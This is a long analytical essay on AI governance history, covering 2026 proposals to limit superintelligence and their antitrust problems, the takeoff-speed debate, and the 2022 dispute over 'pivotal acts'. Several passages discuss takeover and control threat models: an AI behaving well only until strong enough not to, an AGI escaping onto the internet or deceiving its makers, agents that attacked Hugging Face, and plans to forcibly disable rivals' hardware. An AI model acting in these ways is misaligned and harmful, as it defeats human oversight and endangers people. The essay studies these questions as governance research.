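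On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people, which developers could move as safety techniques improved. They also proposed requiring each developer to show it has sufficient safeguards before passing the next capability threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published OpenAI's progress on it even though competitors could learn from this. They want many successful companies "rather than a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

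Like the 2018 clause, this proposal addresses the worry about a rushed race, but it doesn't rely on a single leader. It needs a measure that every company trusts and enough agreement that nobody gains by ignoring the limits, but nobody has to decide which rival is value-aligned or which will reach AGI first. One weakness of perplexity as the measure is that a model's skill at predicting text may not track how well it can hack a network or do AI research. The number of parties also makes agreement harder. OpenAI could have honoured its 2018 promise with the cooperation of one rival, but a single determined company could undo a pacing agreement by staying outside it.

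An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts have been especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. Holland & Knight warn that a plaintiff could describe a pacing agreement as rivals agreeing to restrict output or slow innovation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research, would give only partial protection.

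Amodei had asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. On 19 September, *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reported that American competition specialists feared the slowdown could amount to an illegal agreement. Two days later, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) described a suit alleging that the four companies had coordinated to slow development, possibly harming their paying subscribers. By early October, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026), AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption.

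Regulators were unenthusiastic about an antitrust exemption, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their remarks. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from newcomers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said there was no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine collaboration on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

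Kanter's point is persuasive for some kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, and laboratories that warned one another about a dangerous flaw in their models would be doing something similar. But the agencies distinguished such information from companies' prices, output and plans. An agreement about when to train or release a model concerns output and plans, so it is much harder to fit under the 2014 statement. Altman's position was that OpenAI could start on safety cases and outside auditors without waiting for an exemption or legislation. A company can adopt those measures alone, but a shared limit on capability only works if competitors agree to it.

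The stop-and-assist clause would raise the same antitrust problem more acutely. OpenAI could probably withdraw from the race on its own without breaking antitrust law, because a company is generally free to stop making a product. But a "case-by-case agreement" with a rival to stop competing is close to the clearest example of what the law exists to prevent, and a merger of two leading laboratories would also invite a challenge. The founders wrote the clause when OpenAI sold nothing, so the question would hardly have come up. On 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether an agreement among AI companies to slow their releases for safety was ordinary cooperation or needed special protection.

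## The argument over how fast AI would take off, 2008 to 2021

When OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a leading project, it was natural to assume that a leading project would exist. By 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories were discussing how several close competitors might slow down together. Part of that change in expectations goes back to a long argument, mostly on blogs, about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. The participants disagreed about how quickly AI would improve and about whether the improvement would happen inside one project or across a whole economy. The second question matters more for whether there will be a single winner.

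### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, the economist who had modelled a race to colonize space, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the Singularity Institute, in a long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts, and the institute later published the debate as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Hanson and Yudkowsky used "foom" to mean an AI that rapidly improves its own capabilities. According to Dai and Crowley's reference entry, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, they argued about it again in person in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014.

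Yudkowsky expected a local breakthrough. Each improvement an AI made to its own design would make it better at finding the next, and past some threshold it would need little outside help. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in December 1942. If a thousand neutrons in a uranium pile lead on average to 999.4 in the next round, the reaction dies away, but if they lead to 1,000.6, it keeps growing. Fermi's pile crossed that line, and its output doubled about every two minutes. An AI project might likewise look unimpressive for years and then change very quickly. Yudkowsky also pointed to the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, although chimpanzees have nothing like human technology. If a few design changes made that much difference, a small team might find the equivalent changes in software,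 and its rivals might not be able to use them because their systems worked differently.

Hanson accepted that growth could become extremely fast, but he objected to the idea that one small group would capture it. By his estimates, the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and about every 15 years under industry, and he thought the next change could bring the doubling time down to weeks. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a simple version of his view, in which various people invent and improve technologies and each invention becomes a starting point for the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. Innovations also spread more easily than they once did, so the people who start a new kind of growth tend to keep less of the advantage.

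Much of the disagreement was about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought that a capable mind needed an enormous stock of specific knowledge and skills, which many firms would build up and sell to one another. Yudkowsky thought that a few general methods could provide most of a mind's capability, so one team might be the only one to have them.

Later developments favour Yudkowsky on one point and Hanson on another. In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning, the method behind current AI, had scaled and generalized much faster and earlier than he had argued in his debate with Hanson. General methods did go a very long way, which fits Yudkowsky's view better than Hanson's. But they needed huge amounts of data and computing power, which several large companies could afford and a small team could not. That makes a secret breakthrough in a basement less likely, although it doesn't rule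 out one large company pulling ahead.

### Christiano's four-year doubling

By 2018 Paul Christiano had become the best-known advocate of a position like Hanson's. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined in terms that could be checked against economic statistics: world output would double over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

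World output normally grows at about 3% a year and takes over twenty years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Suppose output grows by 10%, 15%, 20% and 35% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. If output instead grows at 3% a year for four years and doubles in the fifth, it rises by only about 13% before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff counts as fast.

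"Slow" is a misleading name, because Christiano's test describes a world economy growing six times faster than usual before the most dramatic change begins. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a shorter version of the case, Christiano wrote that the disagreement is mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful AGI. He thought weaker systems would "already have radically transformed the world" by then.

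He argues that many people will be trying to build powerful AI. For most things, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the best one, so somebody will usually make it first. It might cost more to run, fail more often, or handle fewer kinds of work. But a slightly worse version of an extremely intelligent AI would still bring economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. When the best system arrives, its owner will face rivals that already have something nearly as good, which is a reason to doubt that the owner would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

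Nuclear weapons are the most awkward counterexample, because no slightly worse atomic bomb came first. Christiano argued that physics explains the jump, since nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material to work. He didn't see an equally strong reason to expect such a gap in AI. He also answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution had not been selecting them for their ability to do science, so their poor performance doesn't show that a slightly smaller or less refined brain must be hopeless at it. AI developers, by contrast, work on useful abilities at every stage.

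The most questionable step in Christiano's argument is the claim that an AI system nearly as good as the best is nearly as valuable. This is true of translation or factory management, where a system that makes a few more mistakes still earns most of the money. But in a contest to find flaws in an enemy's computer network, the slightly better side might find them first and win outright. So a smooth economic takeoff could still include a sharp military one. Christiano himself put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%.

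His test has a further problem, raised by Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then working on AI forecasting. Somebody could lose control of a dangerous AI, or a country could gain an unbeatable lead, before the growth figures changed. New technology can even lower measured output for a while, as firms spend money reorganizing before they see a return. The absence of a four-year doubling would then be weak evidence of how long anyone had to respond.

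In work for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, Kokotajlo also checked whether the economy had ever broken the general pattern by doubling in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. Kokotajlo found one likely exception at about the start of agriculture, around 9000 BC, though records that old are sparse. Output also doubled in the 300 years after 1300 without having doubled in the 1,200 years before. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and it fell between 1100 and 1300, so the later growth was partly a recovery. The historical pattern gives Christiano some support, though the one likely exception was among the largest changes in human history.

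### Drexler's services

Christiano's argument allowed for powerful general agents, as long as weaker ones came first. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether the AI that transformed the world had to be an agent at all. He worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and presented his idea at an AI safety workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019. The full version appeared that month as a book-length report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019).

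Drexler started from the observation that people make AI systems through research and development, and that these systems perform tasks. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee 2021), a student paper about the proposal, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a specific task, using bounded resources in bounded time. For example, a translation service translates a document and stops. It may be far better than any human translator without having any plans beyond that task.

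Research and development is also a collection of tasks. One service could gather training data, while others proposed designs, ran the training and tested the results. As developers automate more of these tasks, AI services increasingly produce better AI services in a feedback loop. Drexler called the end point comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, a range of services that can do any task people want and develop new services on demand. In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler (2019) told the workshop that "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI." According to the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he saw agents as one kind of product that provides services, and didn't think that progress in AI had to depend on them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a widely read summary of the report, the AI researcher Rohin Shah (2019) drew out a surprising consequence, that an intelligence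 explosion could happen before anybody built a single general agent.

Drexler's account removes one of Bostrom's main reasons for expecting a winner to use its lead. Bostrom had argued that a unified AI would have no fellow conspirators to fear and might value every extra resource as much as the last. A collection of services owned by various companies isn't a single agent with its own ambitions, and a company that lacks a good service can buy one from another company. Drexler also argued that a world that had already put strong AI services to work on its security need not be vulnerable to a superintelligent agent built later.

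But human ambitions would remain, so a government or company could keep the best research services to itself, improve them faster than anyone else and use the results to dominate. Drexler's model shows how an intelligence explosion could occur without a machine that wants to take over, but not that the organizations running the services would remain about equally powerful.

The other difficulty is that people might turn the services into an agent. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who had discussed the idea with Drexler several times, found it important but was sceptical about many of the conclusions, as he wrote in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) on his blog, Thinking Complete. One pressure towards integration is that many customers would like a machine to pursue an open-ended goal, such as making money, with little supervision. Drexler could reply that a set of services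 does everything the productive economy needs, but an investor who only wants a larger bank balance would still gladly pay for an agent to get it.

Speed gives companies another reason to integrate AI services. Suppose a project has twenty steps, a service completes each in a minute, and a manager takes an hour to decide what to do after each one. The project takes more than twenty hours, almost all of it the manager's time. A competitor that lets an AI make the decisions could finish in well under an hour. The more capable the separate services become, the more a company loses by keeping people between them. Once the services exist, integrating them may need little more than a system that plans and calls on the others.

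Drexler had not claimed that nobody would build agents, so their arrival doesn't refute him. In 2023 he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although large language models differed from anything he had anticipated. His judgment seems fair for AI development, which many people and systems share, but it is more doubtful as a reason for reassurance. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were not bounded services, and a single general model can now do many tasks that Drexler would have divided among specialized ones.

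### Sudden and explosive

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same Oxford institute, separated two parts of the case for sudden change in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020). One was "sudden emergence", a quick jump from systems far short of AGI to AGI itself. The other was an "explosive aftermath", in which AGI's capabilities grow very quickly once it exists. He thought that writers had assumed the two went together because nobody had clearly distinguished them, and that a sudden emergence was unlikely.

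The usual argument for an intelligence explosion depends on a sudden jump in AI's ability to do research. If no AI can do research one day and one AI can do it as well as the best people the next, a new source of research effort has appeared overnight. If AI instead takes over research gradually, doing 10% of the work, then 30%, then 60%, the first AGI adds only a little more. Growth may already be very fast by then, but no one project suddenly gets the benefit. The sudden scenario is often called the "brain in a box", because a system with broad human abilities arrives in a world with little else like it. Garfinkel discussed this scenario at length, along with what would follow if progress were smooth, in an interview, Lempel, Wiblin and Harris's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020).

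Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, had already worked on this question at AI Impacts. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from February 2018, examined how often a single advance had put a technology more than about ten years ahead of its previous trend, and found such jumps rare. The group found the arguments that AGI would be an exception "uncompelling, but not decisively so". It also thought that a decisive strategic advantage arguably required a large jump of this kind, which would make both unlikely.

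Some readers thought Garfinkel had shown only that people took the older arguments too literally. In their view, an AI could still have dangerous goals, and growth could still be rapid, even if neither began with a sudden jump. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, a 2020 post, makes a similar point by distinguishing discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress. Later, Tom Davidson, an AI forecaster, built an economic model in which change was continuous and still very fast. Astral Codex Ten reports that his model takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within another year. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

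By about 2020, the idea of a sudden jump in AI capability had lost support, but one project might still dominate under smooth growth, depending on what happens to a small lead.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same growth curve, with one always three months ahead. If capability doubles every twelve months, the leader is always 2^(3/12), or about 1.19, times as capable as its rival. The absolute gap keeps growing, but the rival always has about 84% of the leader's capability.

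Now suppose that growth is hyperbolic, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. In a simple version, a project's capability equals 1 divided by the time left until its blow-up date, when the formula gives infinity, as Bostrom's accelerating curve also does. The follower's blow-up date is three months after the leader's.

| Months until the leader's blow-up date | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio |
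|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/12 | 1/15 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

With a week to go, the ratio would be about 14. The follower is still exactly three months behind, but far more progress happens in three months near the end of the curve than at the beginning.

This kind of growth passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. On a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half of the time left before the curve reaches infinity. If that point is eight years away, world output doubles over the next four years, and it doesn't double within a single year until two years remain. A takeoff can therefore be slow by his definition, with years of warning, and still end in a period when a three-month lead gives a large advantage.

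The table also depends on each project improving only through its own efforts. In that case its growth rate, the percentage by which it improves each month, is proportional to its own capability, so the leader always has the higher rate. If every project can instead use what the others discover, each one's growth rate is proportional to their combined capability. Total capability still follows a hyperbolic curve, but all the projects grow by the same percentage at any moment, so a leader that starts 1.25 times as capable as its rival is still 1.25 times as capable when the curve ends. These two cases express Hanson's disagreement with Yudkowsky mathematically, since growth may be explosive in both and they differ only in whether projects share discoveries.

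The case for a single winner therefore depends on feedback that is strong enough for growth to accelerate, stays mostly inside the leading project, and keeps growth accelerating for long enough. If the leader reaches a limit three months before its blow-up date, the ratio peaks at 2 and the follower draws level three months later. The final ratio also has to be large enough for domination, and nobody knows how to calculate that threshold. A project four times as capable as any one rival may not be able to dominate a coalition of ten.

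People who expect many close competitors can base that view on steady exponential growth, or on accelerating growth if discoveries spread quickly or the lead is short. Computer chips provide some evidence for steady growth. Their density kept doubling for decades, although economists have estimated that each doubling came to need about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If AI research gets harder at a similar rate, even a large supply of automated researchers might only keep progress steady. The choice between the curves depends on how much AI speeds up AI research and how quickly rivals catch up. A later section gives the measurements made since 2022.

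### Kokotajlo's hoarded lead, and his correction

In August 2019 Kokotajlo argued that the sceptics had gone too far in inferring many competitors from a smooth takeoff. He was answering the view, often supported by citing Christiano, that AI would be something like the Industrial Revolution. Growth would be continuous and spread over many projects, which would trade with and steal technology from one another. In Kokotajlo's paraphrase, there would always be projects "only slightly less powerful" than the leader, and coalitions would form to balance it.

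Kokotajlo replied that if technology advances 10 to 100 times faster in an AI takeoff, a lead of about four months to three years would be equivalent to a 30-year lead in the Industrial Revolution. According to a summary of his argument, 30-year leads have historically been enough for a state to gain a decisive advantage. A project could plausibly stay a few months ahead of its competitors, particularly if it hoarded its innovations while reading everything its rivals published. The argument depends on how fast secrets leak. If AI speeds up technology tenfold and also makes leaks ten times faster, for example through better spying, the leader is no further ahead than before.

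A few months later Kokotajlo decided that an important part of this was wrong. When readers were choosing the best posts of 2019 for a retrospective collection, he recommended against including his own and wrote an improved version with an explanation of the flaw. He had come to think that a strong force automatically works against a decisive advantage, and that this force grows with the number of projects that share in the takeoff. Being spread over many projects is a large part of what people mean by a soft takeoff, so the correction affects the case he was trying to make.

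Suppose, for example, that technology advances ten times faster than before and a project can keep its discoveries secret for three years. If the project does nearly all the world's research, its secrets give it a lead equal to 30 years of progress at the old speed. If it does only a tenth of the research, and the other projects share their results with everyone, its lead is equal to only 3 years at the old speed, which would seldom be enough to dominate. It would need to do a much larger share of the research, keep its secrets for much longer, or work in a takeoff ten times faster still.

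One reader objected that the central claim remained true, and Kokotajlo agreed. A soft takeoff can still produce a decisive advantage if one project does a large share of the work, perhaps because it owns much of the computing power. However, a company that doesn't sell its best technology gives up the income it needs to buy that computing power, while its competitors can trade with one another. A rich state could bear this cost more easily than a company, so the argument applies more strongly to government projects than to the commercial laboratories that people mostly had in mind in 2019.

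### Critch on a world with many actors

If many projects stay close together in capability, the world avoids a takeover by one of them. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord, two Oxford researchers, listed some advantages of this outcome. It would probably keep the balance of power closer to the existing one, leaving more time for work on safety. The world would also be less exposed to a failure in a single AI, such as one that behaved well only until it was strong enough to stop doing so. They thought a slow takeoff made this outcome more likely, because companies would license copies of their AI and competitors would have time to catch up. But they thought it was unclear whether the outcome was good overall.

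On 31 March 2021 Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI safety researcher, published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction and no single person or machine causes it. In one, companies adopt software that automates management because those that do so outperform the rest. The automated companies then trade mostly with each other for materials, machines and electricity, until the whole network, which Critch called a production web, can run without anyone outside it. It keeps growing until it has used up or ruined things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

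Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that carries on in much the same way whichever agents perform its parts. His examples include wars and economies. If one company in his story refused to automate, another would take its customers and the web of automated companies would still grow. Removing the worst company would make little difference for the same reason. Critch wanted researchers to study such processes as well as individual AI systems.

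The best objection is that shareholders would hardly want an automated company to make the planet uninhabitable, and if the company really does serve them, it is hard to say at what point it would start acting against them. Critch's answer was the competitive pressure to produce, which is part of every version of the story. Each owner may gain from a little more production while the damage falls on everybody, as with pollution today. Ordinary pollution has not killed everyone, partly because governments can regulate the companies that cause it. The story therefore depends on governments being too slow, too dependent on the companies or too worried about foreign competition to step in. That isn't certain, but competitive pressure of this kind already affects AI developers, as shown by the second section's account of companies asking one another to slow down.

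The sceptics Hanson, Christiano and Drexler gave reasons to expect that AI would be spread among many actors. If Critch is right, someone could accept all of those reasons and still think the result would be a catastrophe. His argument doesn't make a single winner more likely or more attractive.

### What Dafoe took from the argument

Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, wrote two papers that show how much of this entered governance research. The first, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), is a long research agenda finished six months after Christiano's post. In its *GovAI Annual Report 2018* (Dafoe 2018), the centre called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce researchers to the field.

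The agenda begins its technical part with takeoff because so much depends on it. Dafoe writes that if progress is sudden and broad, much of the work he proposes on which capabilities come first would be unproductive, because most of them would arrive "at the same explosive moment". Without taking a side, he cites Yudkowsky and Bostrom for rapid general progress, and Hanson, Christiano and Grace among the sceptics of the local version of it. He says the sceptics' view is also "implicit to most mainstream perspectives" and is supported by the tendency of technological progress to be "gradual, piecemeal, uneven, and spatially diffuse".

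The idea of a single dominant actor remains throughout the agenda. Dafoe defines decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's words and calls it an "extreme form of power advantage", more likely where it helps to move first or attack. He asks whether it is robustly true that "races are more dangerous the smaller the margin of the leader", and suggests that leaders in a dangerous race might be wise to keep their capabilities from spreading. In a section on ending a race, he asks whether one or several competitors could unilaterally achieve "stabilization" of the world "without risking catastrophe", and he refers to the desirable properties of a "candidate world hegemon". He also discusses a few firms dominating the world market, international safety standards and an inspection agency, all of which suit a world with several developers.

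Two years later, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2020), a shorter essay on how such research can help, gave the alternatives more prominence. It describes three compatible perspectives. The superintelligence perspective focuses on an AI agent far more capable than people, and Dafoe considers it "most illuminating under scenarios involving fast takeoff". In the ecology perspective, the world contains many kinds of AI systems, including Drexler's services and the evolved digital workers in Hanson's *The Age of Em*. The third treats AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes wages, surveillance and the balance of military power even without a superintelligent agent.

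Dafoe also explains what each perspective implies about where to direct effort. The more a person worries that "a machine agent may achieve decisive strategic advantage", especially through rapid self-improvement beginning soon, the more that person should "focus on those groups who are most likely to incubate superintelligence". This is the older strategy of finding the leading project and helping it to behave well. The other perspectives spread the risk over many more scenarios and give existing institutions a larger role, so they call for experts on nuclear deterrence, competition law and many other fields. His example of a harm without a single culprit is the combustion engine, which contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombing and climate change through many people's choices.

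Dafoe concluded that the field needed "a broad and diverse portfolio". He distinguished this from some other work by people concerned with the long-term future, because he also wanted to prepare for "more conventional scenarios of AI development". In the 2020 essay, he draws on Drexler and Hanson to widen the field beyond scenarios with a single winner, but he doesn't say that Christiano or Garfinkel had refuted the older view. He notes that the general-purpose-technology perspective was already the closest to what most economists and policy analysts thought, so at least part of the shift could have come from bringing such people into the field. He thought that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research lay in training and connecting them, rather than in their written answers.

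## The 2022 dispute over pivotal acts

The takeoff debate did not settle what a careful project should do if it built AGI first, since others could still build an unsafe one a little later. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, called the Singularity Institute until 2013) thought the project would have to use its AGI to end that danger, a step they called a pivotal act. In April 2022 Critch, who had written a year earlier about catastrophes with no single culprit, argued that an AI company does harm merely by planning a pivotal act.

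### What counts as pivotal

The term "pivotal act" comes from Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas about AI safety. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. "Pivotal" at first also covered equally large disasters, but by late 2021 researchers used it only for good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

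Yudkowsky made the definition strict because almost any project can claim some connection with human survival, and he wanted to stop people from using such claims to justify work they already found comfortable. For example, a paper on truck drivers who lose their jobs to robotic cars might help prevent unemployment, which might keep economies growing, which might make countries less hostile and an arms race less likely. He compared AI research to dealing from a deck that contains a few aces, which represent superintelligences. Red aces are good and black aces are bad. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

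The definition of a pivotal act doesn't require force. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster, so that a century of safety research takes less than four days. Another example is making people much more intelligent. But Arbital also lists preventing hostile superintelligences from arising, preferably for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage, and most of the later argument was about this example. A unified world government that monitored dangerous technologies is only a borderline case, so creating a singleton wouldn't automatically count as a pivotal act.

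The idea was also meant to help engineers. An AI that can do anything is very hard to make safe, and one that can do nothing important is easy to make safe but useless. Yudkowsky wanted to find a single task that a more limited AI could do and that would change the situation.

### MIRI's chain of reasoning in 2017

In 2017, MIRI's senior staff concluded that AGI was probably closer than they had thought (MIRI, *2017 Updates and Strategy*, 2017). In a fundraising post that December, MIRI (2017) described how things might go well, working backwards from the desired future.

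MIRI thought humanity would need a long stable period to decide what sort of future it wanted, because a hurried choice would probably go badly wrong. Before that period could begin, somebody had to end what MIRI called the acute risk period, in which AGI might destroy the world within a few decades. This would take some powerful new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get it in time was an AGI that carried out a small set of scientific and engineering tasks. The AGI should have no more capability than those tasks needed. Its developers would have to understand in detail how it worked and have a large enough lead to spend time on safety.

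MIRI called a project fit to do this "strategically adequate". It would need tight security, trustworthy leaders and a commitment to the common good, among other things, and MIRI didn't think any existing project qualified. The developer could be anything from a small start-up to a multinational collaboration. The chain was MIRI's forecast of the most likely route to a good outcome, though some readers took it for MIRI's own plan to build AGI. MIRI also wanted the world to put some resources into other routes.

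The post describes a pivotal act without using the term, which spread later. The LessWrong post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* includes a personal recollection of hearing the term discussed only from 2020, and much more often once MIRI released a series of conversations with other researchers in late 2021. In the first of these, held that September, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what the leading developers could do. Yudkowsky sketched a best case in which only a few actors would have AGI for three months to two years, and one of them would have to do something in that time to stop the rest of the world from destroying itself.

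Yudkowsky's usual example was disabling the world's advanced AI chips. He told Ngo that he didn't plan to do this, and that it wasn't even a good choice, because an AI would need a great deal of careful alignment (getting it to do what its makers intend) to do it without killing people. He used it to show roughly how powerful the act would have to be, and how far it would fall outside the range of politically acceptable ideas. He had a better act in mind, but he said it was just as unacceptable and didn't name it.

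Ngo suggested using AI to make faster progress on alignment instead. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous, since the AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. He would rather use a superintelligence for a hard engineering task.

### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" on 5 June 2022. Most of its numbered points explain why he expected alignment to fail, and the pivotal act comes in near the beginning, to establish how capable an AI somebody will have to align. The argument runs as follows:

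1. An AGI above some level of capability will kill everyone if its makers have not aligned it, so they have to succeed on the first try at that level.
2. The ability to build such a system spreads. About two years after the leader can destroy the world, five others can, and after that weaker and weaker actors can too.
3. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only delay this, unless progress in both computer hardware and software stopped everywhere.
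4. A careful group that builds only a weak, safe AI doesn't solve the problem, because some other group will build a dangerous one a few months later.
5. Somebody must therefore use AGI, while few actors have it, to prevent the others from building an unaligned one.
6. People can't do this now, because their opponents are about as capable as they are. They would need an AI that could find and carry out steps they couldn't work out for themselves.
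7. An AI that capable isn't safe merely by being weak, so its makers must have aligned it already.

In the sixth and seventh steps, he claimed that there are no weak pivotal acts. People had looked for something an AI could do that was too limited to be dangerous but strong enough to stop every other project, and he thought they had failed because no such thing exists. He wrote that letting a language model explain science to the public might be nice, but it wouldn't stop Facebook's researchers six months later.

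He set a very low standard for success. He would accept an AGI that did the necessary task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

The weak point is the sixth step, which treats the opponents as fixed. A weak AI may well be unable to physically stop every rival, but it might frighten or persuade governments, which could do things next year that nobody can do today. Yudkowsky considered this and thought governments would fail to act, but that is a judgment about politics, while the rest of his argument is mostly about technology.

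### Critch on what the intention does

Critch had already argued against this step in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published on 19 April 2022. His target was narrower than Arbital's definition of a pivotal act. He objected to a plan for an AGI development team to forcibly shut down every other AGI project by sabotage, threats or manipulated publicity, even if nobody got hurt.

He asked readers to picture an institution that spends years preparing for this. It would have to hire people willing to take, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Such people would find it hard to trust neighbouring institutions, which would then stop wanting to work with them. Relations inside would also suffer as the team grew, because members would know one another less well and new hires with ordinary opinions would look like outsiders who might betray the plan. If the team got a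 powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could shut it down or defend themselves, and it might do something rash that raised the risk of extinction.

Critch also thought the argument for the plan was invalid. He accepted its first premise, that AGI could cause human extinction without very careful alignment. He also accepted the second, that if the first group built a safe AGI and the others carried on, one of them would probably build an unsafe one, but he changed its wording from what "the group allows" to what "the world allows". He didn't think it followed that the first group should use its AGI to destroy the others' hardware. He argued that a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI, and that it can show these to influential neutral people who didn't believe they were possible. Those people can then help to bring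 in regulation. In his view, the argument wrongly assumes that one company has to do everything itself at the last minute.

He agreed that humanity should develop ways to disable hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, since this would do much less damage than explosives. But he objected to AGI companies planning to build and use that capacity themselves. He argued that an AGI invading other people's property to destroy their hardware would be frightening in itself and might be deceiving its makers. The plan would also do harm long before anyone carried it out. Competitors would race harder to keep some control over the future and over how people approach safety. Word would get out as employees changed jobs, and rivals who feared for their own physical safety would take more risks.

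*Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* illustrates its claim with a small model in which two equally capable developers each decide whether to pursue AI aggressively. The present situation is worth 0 to both, a catastrophe is worth −1, and a friendly AI is worth more to the developer that builds it than to the other. Whoever builds it gains immediate control of all other AI development.

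Suppose that aggressive development has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, which is worth −1 to each of two developers, and that control is worth 0.5 to the winner and −0.5 to the loser. If neither races, each gets 0. If only one races, it can expect 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.05, and the other can expect −0.65. If both race with equal chances of winning, each can expect −0.3, which is better than −0.65. So both race, and both do worse than if neither had. If the winner would leave its rival mostly alone, so that control was worth only 0.1 to the winner and −0.1 to the loser, a lone racer could expect −0.23, and neither developer would have a reason to start.

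This supports Critch's claim about racing, with two qualifications. The second case leaves out the danger that the rival later builds an unsafe AI, which a pivotal act is meant to prevent. The result also depends on how risky the developers think AI is. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, neither would start a race in either case, so the plan would mainly provoke people who thought the danger was modest.

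There is also some evidence for the fear. OpenAI's founders competed with DeepMind partly because they worried about a dictatorship under Hassabis. DeepMind had not announced a pivotal act, so suspicion alone had the kind of effect Critch describes.

### An outcome without a single act

In June 2022, twelve days after "AGI Ruin", Critch published a sequel, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He agreed with Yudkowsky that nothing weak could put the world on a safer path alone, and took this as a reason not to want any one institution to attempt it. He still wanted humanity to change course. He distinguished a pivotal outcome, a world on a safer path, from a pivotal act, in which a single person, institution or AI brings that outcome about. Many states and companies might instead bring it about in pieces, which he called a pivotal process.

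His example was an "immune system" for AI, in which the internet would become far more secure and a network of devices in many countries would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part. He thought the process would be safer because the world would change gradually, and easier because it would alarm fewer people and wouldn't require a laboratory full of staff who think like villains. He added that an employer might worry that developers willing to break other companies' boundaries for the greater good would one day do the same to their own company. He didn't promise that the coordination would succeed.

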